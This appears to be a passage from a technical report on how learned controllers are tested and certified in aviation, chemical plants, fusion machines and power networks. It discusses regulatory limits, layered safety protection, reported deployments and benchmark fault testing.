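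Reinforcement learning fits these steps badly. Its data come from the controller's own attempts in a simulator, so engineers have no fixed, labelled data set to inspect and must justify the simulator and the reward instead. EASA's March 2024 guidance concentrates on supervised learning from a fixed data set, so it does not fully address the method used to train the X-62A agents and the racing drones' controllers.

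### EASA's limit on critical functions

EASA classifies AI systems by the role people play. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it can decide and act under human oversight. At Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. Most of the applications Waller lists for the agency in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* are modest, such as spotting other aircraft in camera images or helping mechanics find a fault.

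A system's level of autonomy is separate from its level of danger. EASA's 2024 concept paper points out that even a Level 1 system could be safety-critical. A display that only advises the pilot could still cause a crash if the pilot had no other way to notice that it was wrong.

According to the concept paper, EASA will for now accept only applications whose learned part contains nothing at assurance level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. It also forbids lowering the assurance level of items inside the learned part. EASA's reasons are that it has little experience with the guidance and that nobody yet has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the most demanding objectives. It promises to revisit the limit as experience grows.

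Where gaps remain in learning assurance, EASA's concept paper suggests monitoring the network's output and recovering through "a traditional backup system". A designer is more likely to need a backup as the function becomes more critical, and the backup may have to be independent of the network. It cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment. A fully learned controller has no such backup, so it cannot use EASA's preferred remedy.

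Binding rules are still being developed. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, DS.AI.010, the specification that sets the scope, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. The article gives a fully autonomous flight control system as an example of an excluded system.

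The source is an unsigned post on a drone blog, and EASA's short summary of the proposal does not mention exclusions, so a manufacturer should check the legal text before relying on the post. The post also lists the proposal's assurance levels as AL2 to AL6, which would fit a scheme that leaves out the strictest level. If the post is right, the proposal would be less restrictive than the concept paper, which also rules out hazardous failures.

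AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The proposed guidance now covers more than the rules do. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations where the human is "either remotely present, or not present". It is the first issue to cover controllers with no person to fall back on. But it is a draft of non-binding guidance, and the announcement does not mention lifting the limit on levels A and B.

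EASA also does not treat a human in the loop as sufficient protection. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. It would not be realistic for an unstable aircraft that goes out of control within a second or two.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that an applicant proposes a use of machine learning, then agrees with the FAA in an "issue paper" on what evidence will be sufficient. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk functions. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which engineers freeze before service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Its first approvals will cover only learned systems, so NASA's F-15 network would not qualify.

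Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D. Collins submitted the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA approved the agreed method. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers should be able to compare their answers on as many flights as they like. A network that learned to stabilise an aircraft by trial and error has no conventional algorithm to compare against.

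Some collision-avoidance research exploits a similar advantage, using a network to compress a large table of precomputed advice. A safety net can keep the parts of the table where the network has not proved reliable, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents this as a way to certify neural networks. But the table is a non-learned fallback, and it exists only because somebody had already solved the problem without a network.

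The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first release is planned for mid-2026. That release would cover only levels C and D, because the working group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The FAA also worries that the draft focuses more on how engineers develop a network than on how good the finished network is. It wants evidence about the network itself, such as its expected error, how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. A stress test can supply some of this evidence directly. For a flight controller, testers would have to measure sensitivity to input changes in the closed loop.

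### Is there a route for a fully learned flight controller?

On an airliner, a controller whose failure alone could cause the loss of the aircraft belongs at level A, the most critical level. EASA does not accept learned parts at that level, and the joint standard does not cover them. The FAA's published approach sets no comparable blanket limit, but its step-by-step policy starts with the least critical systems.

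A partly learned controller has better prospects of certification. Under ARP4754, the aviation standard for developing whole systems, a designer can protect against a catastrophic failure with two independent parts, one at level A and the other as low as level C. The network could be the level C part if a conventional monitor and backup at level A could catch all its dangerous errors. This arrangement matches the Simplex architecture from runtime assurance. Without the backup, the network would have to meet level A, and this route to certification would no longer be available.

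Supporters of learned control can object that the limit prevents people from gaining the experience EASA wants before it will reconsider, because experience with altitude advice and image recognition reveals little about stabilising an aircraft. They can also point out that nobody tests conventional flight software for a billion hours. Regulators accept that software because of how engineers developed it and because similar systems have a good record, so it would be a double standard to demand proof by testing only from networks.

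Conventional software deserves its exemption because engineers can support it with evidence they cannot yet produce for a network. When an engineer traces a stall-protection rule to its code, the result holds for every flight in which the rule applies. A network's good score on test data is an average, and a rare, fatal mistake may barely affect it.

EASA's concept paper mentions licensing AI agents much as authorities license pilots, an approach that would not depend on a backup. An examiner would judge what the controller can do instead of how engineers built it. This works for people because their skills carry over. A pilot who lands well in a strong crosswind, for example, can almost certainly land in a light one. Li and colleagues found that most of the car autopilots they tested lacked this consistency. Licensing a network would therefore take far more tests than licensing a pilot.

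It looks easier to start gathering flight experience with lower-risk aircraft. The FAA names experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain experience at lower risk, and in Europe many small drones can fly in low-risk operations without a certified design. A fleet of drones with learned controllers could fly over empty land to build up a record of flight hours, failures and near misses. That record would not transfer directly to an airliner, but it could show whether the failures found in simulation match those that occur in flight.

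## How is learned control of industrial plant tested?

Most chemical plants can shut down when a fault occurs, whereas an aircraft has to reach a runway first. Designers also give these plants several layers of protection, so a learned controller in a plant usually has more non-learned equipment to back it up than one in a car or a drone.

### The layers of a process plant

Four layers can respond in turn if the pressure starts to rise in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points.

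| Layer | How it works | Response to rising pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | A control computer reads sensors and adjusts valves continuously | Turns down the steam that heats the column |
| Alarms and operators | A person responds to an alarm | Cuts the steam or the feed by hand |
| Safety instrumented system | Separate sensors and logic act at a fixed limit | Shuts off the steam |
| Relief valve | A spring gives way at a set pressure | Releases vapour without any computer |

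Basic control consists mostly of PID loops. Each adjusts a valve according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Some plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to set the loops' targets.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electronics, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Both grade safety functions by integrity level. A function needed no more than once a year may fail on up to one demand in 10 at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3.

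IEC 61511 requires basic control to be separate enough from the safety instrumented system that a failure in basic control cannot disable the safety system. Designers therefore usually give the safety system its own sensors, computer and shut-off valves. If both systems relied on one pressure sensor and it stuck at a low reading, basic control would add steam and the safety system would not trip.

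The standard also limits how reliable anyone may assume basic control to be. Unless the control system itself meets IEC 61511, its assumed rate of dangerous failures cannot be below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one in 11 years. Suppose that operators miss one dangerous pressure rise in 10, and that the safety system and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands. If the layers fail independently, all four fail at a rate of

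0.09 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁶ per year.

This helps explain why companies usually put learned control in the first layer. The calculation already allows for failures there, so the network doesn't need a failure rate too low for any test to demonstrate. But it still has to be reasonably reliable, because a network that made a dangerous error every month would raise the accident rate more than a hundredfold.

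Fink, Adiego and colleagues note in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems.

The operator layer is limited by the operators' attention. Romania's Petromidia refinery had more than 2 million alarms a month before a clean-up cut them to under 50,000, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*. An industry guideline recommends at most one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation. Meeting it would take more than 460 operators on duty at 2 million alarms a month and about 12 at 50,000, if they shared the alarms equally.

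### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant works two valves on a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to set the valves by hand, because changes in the weather defeated both PID loops and advanced process control. The chemical company JSR and the control-system maker Yokogawa replaced this manual work with reinforcement learning. Yokogawa (2022) and a later, undated account, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, describe the tests:

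1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller in it.
2. They checked the controller against past operating data, including how it responded when problems had occurred.
3. They gave it live data, and experienced operators judged its proposed valve settings and typed them into the control system.
4. They connected it to the valves, keeping the existing interlocks and emergency shut-off and planning what to do if it malfunctioned.

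The second step is an open-loop test, so it has the same weakness as replaying recorded drives. In the third step, a person closes the loop and can refuse a bad setting. This is feasible for a column that changes over minutes, but not for a car.

The controller then ran the valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and the product met its specification. The operators, who served as the human fallback, phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could switch the controller off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff say they can stop it at any time and return to normal control.

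The plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control and that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant. According to the later account, however, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. If so, most of the year's record belongs to the second version, which weakens the claim that the same model coped with a modified plant.

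One employee put the controller's reliability at 100%. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a failure are still compatible with a failure every 280 hours, and a full year without a failure is compatible with one every four months. Supporting the standard's figure of 10⁻⁵ per hour through operation alone would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

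In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several learned controllers were running a larger process, the unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports first results in which the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. The evaluation was still under way.

The engineers again trained the controllers in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the engineers tested the controllers' responses to a wide range of simulated disturbances and left the plant's interlocks intact. It also claims that the controllers can adapt to situations outside their training, but Yokogawa's own definition says they can do so only "to a certain extent". Neither source gives test results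 for such situations.

Learned control is also becoming a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its plant control system with built-in AI functions, on sale from 19 November 2026.

Other companies keep a person between the model and the valves:

- Evonik's plants in Marl and Antwerp use models trained on more than a million simulations to recommend operating conditions. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports 6% lower steam use in one process after operators got a dashboard with this advice. Evonik is working on sending the results to the control system automatically.
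- In Singapore, Evonik and Imubit (2026) began a pilot in April in which the model only advises.
- At the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, software warns operators of coming alarms. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports five correct forecasts, with warnings an average of 12 minutes ahead. Without the number of false warnings, it is hard to tell how useful they were.

All of these plants run with non-learned protection. Yokkaichi and Fadhili come closest to purely learned control, and both kept their conventional safety functions. The evidence is a handful of company announcements, so an unprotected plant could exist elsewhere.

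### Injected faults and a standard benchmark

Engineers can test a plant controller against simulated faults before it operates real valves. In hardware-in-the-loop tests with a simulated plant, they can also see what happens when a message is late or a connection breaks. Suppose the link to the learned controller fails and the outlet valve stays where it was. If the column then gains 2 cubic metres of liquid an hour and has room for 3 more before the high-level trip, operators have 90 minutes to notice.

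The best-known benchmark for such tests is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that the Eastman engineers Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has 41 measurements, 12 adjustable inputs and a reactor that releases heat. A tester can switch on 20 disturbances:

| Disturbance number | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 8 | The composition of a feed |
| 3, 9, 10 | The temperature of a feed |
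| 4, 5, 11, 12 | The temperature of the cooling water |
| 6, 7 | One feed stops, or the supply pressure of another drops |
| 13 | The speed of the reactions drifts slowly |
| 14, 15 | A cooling-water valve sticks |
| 16–20 | The authors did not disclose the cause |

Without control, the plant soon shuts down even without a disturbance. With a widely used conventional control scheme, it keeps running through most of the disturbances, but losing feed A (disturbance 6) shuts it down within hours. A tester should therefore run the same disturbances with a conventional controller before blaming a learned one for a shutdown.

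The benchmark has a built-in fallback, which stops the simulation if the reactor passes 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if one of three liquid levels gets too high or too low. To test a controller that has no fallback, engineers would need to know what happens beyond those limits, but the model was not built to show that.

Eight limits also make an automatic search for failures harder. A search that uses the smallest margin as its score has to compare kilopascals with degrees. The reactor normally runs about 295 kilopascals below its pressure limit and 55 degrees below its temperature limit. If the pressure margin falls to 100 and the temperature margin to 50, the search scores the temperature margin because 50 is the smaller number, even though pressure has used up two-thirds of its margin and temperature less than a tenth. Dividing each margin by its normal value makes the margins comparable.

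The search may still keep finding violations of the limit that is easiest to break. To avoid this, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, target one limit at a time, sometimes at random and sometimes the most promising. They also replace the network during the search with a few simple linear formulas that imitate it and run faster. In tests run only in simulation, on eight control systems with no backup, their tool covered 138% more of the separate requirements than a leading alternative and found a violation 12.8 times faster.

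### Proofs for a process that never ends

A plant may run for months, so a proof that covers the next 40 seconds is of limited use. Fink and colleagues describe an alternative, the barrier function, which can cover unlimited time. Engineers look for a function B of the plant's state that is

- zero or less in every starting state,
- above zero in every unsafe state,
- never higher after a control step than before it.

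If a barrier certificate can be found, the plant can never reach an unsafe state. Suppose a controller should hold a tank at 30 °C and must never let it reach 60 °C, and each step reduces the tank's distance from 30 °C by a tenth. Then B = |T − 30| − 20, where T is the tank's temperature in °C, is a barrier certificate for any start between 10 and 50 °C. B is at most zero in that range, is at least 10 from 60 °C upward, and falls with every step until the tank is at 30 °C.

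Finding such a function for a large network and proving that it works is still a research problem. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, has started with simpler questions, such as whether a network that regulates a cooling tower can ever command a given range of fan speeds.

### Fusion plasma

In fusion research, learned controllers already act too fast for a person to take over. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network trained in a simulator had controlled the magnetic coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses a magnetic field to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. A conventional controller started each pulse and then handed over to the network. TCV's pulses last at most about three seconds, so the practical fallback was to end the pulse.

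The company Next Step Fusion later tested a similar controller on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego nearly twice the size of TCV. According to NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion*, the network turned raw magnetic readings directly into coil commands. It controlled only one set of coils, so the machine's other systems did not depend on it.

PACMAN, a framework from Princeton, combines several learned models that predict the behaviour of the plasma in a fusion machine and adjust the machine. SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* describes five experiments on a working machine. The framework checks its measurements for errors and repeats the whole loop about every 20 milliseconds, while an attentive operator needs seconds. People still set the goals, and the machine's safety protections remained in place.

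Kowal (2026) reports in *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie* that in one experiment PACMAN detected an instability about 200 milliseconds in advance and prevented it. That is enough time for ten control cycles but too little for a human to react. A single success is little evidence of how often such warnings come too late.

Because trial and error on a real tokamak is expensive and risky, researchers in Hong Kong and at Carnegie Mellon University built RL4F, a benchmark for assessing plasma controllers without using the machine, according to 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026). Like recorded drives, recorded pulses show only what followed from the actions actually taken, so judging a new controller's choices requires a model of how the plasma would have responded to them.

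### When shutting down is dangerous

Stopping a plant is not always safe. In a reactor whose contents release heat as they react, closing the feed valve leaves the unreacted material inside. If cooling fails too, the temperature rises by

(unreacted mass × heat released per kilogram) / (total mass × specific heat).

Suppose a reactor at 80 °C holds 5,000 kilograms of mixture with a specific heat of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. Of this, 1,000 kilograms have yet to react, and each will release 500 kilojoules. That heat would raise the temperature by 50 degrees, to 130 °C. If the mixture starts to decompose at 120 °C, shutting off the feed and the power would cause the accident.

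The controller therefore has to keep the unreacted material below 800 kilograms. A learned controller rewarded for saving heat might run the reactor cooler, which slows the reaction and lets unreacted material build up while the temperature looks safe, so testers should track both. As well as stopping, the non-learned fallback has to take action, for example by starting backup cooling or adding a chemical that halts the reaction.

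Plasma control has a similar problem. An abrupt loss of control can cause a disruption, in which the plasma loses its heat and current in a fraction of a second and strains the surrounding structure. To stop gently, the current must be lowered under working control until the end. In a large machine, injecting frozen pellets can spread the heat and limit the damage, but it doesn't prevent the disruption.

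On a power network, a shutdown that protects one generator can endanger the others. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose, and these losses raised it further. Learned control did not cause the blackout, but if many power stations ran the same learned controller, one misreading could disconnect them all at once.

### The risk of needless shutdowns

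Even where stopping is safe, the restart that follows can be dangerous because temperatures and levels are changing and operators do more by hand. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery after operators overfilled a column during a restart.

Suppose one restart in 10,000 ends in a serious accident. A plant that trips needlessly every month then has 1.2 × 10⁻³ such accidents a year, over 1,000 times the rate at which all four layers failed in the column example. Removing the safety system in that example would raise the rate only to about 10⁻⁴ a year. The better remedy is to eliminate the needless trips, which may also lead operators to bypass the safety system.

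Engineers reduce false trips by installing three sensors and requiring two to agree. If each sensor gives a false trip signal once in ten years and takes a day to repair, the three together give 0.3 false signals per year, and the chance that another sensor fails during a repair is about 0.00055. If the sensors fail independently, false trips then occur about once in 6,000 years.

Having three sensors does not help if the learned controller itself causes the trips. A controller that saves steam by running close to a limit will cross it after a small disturbance, and all three sensors will correctly register the crossing. Testers can detect this problem in simulation by counting trips over months of ordinary operation and comparing the total with the conventional controller's.
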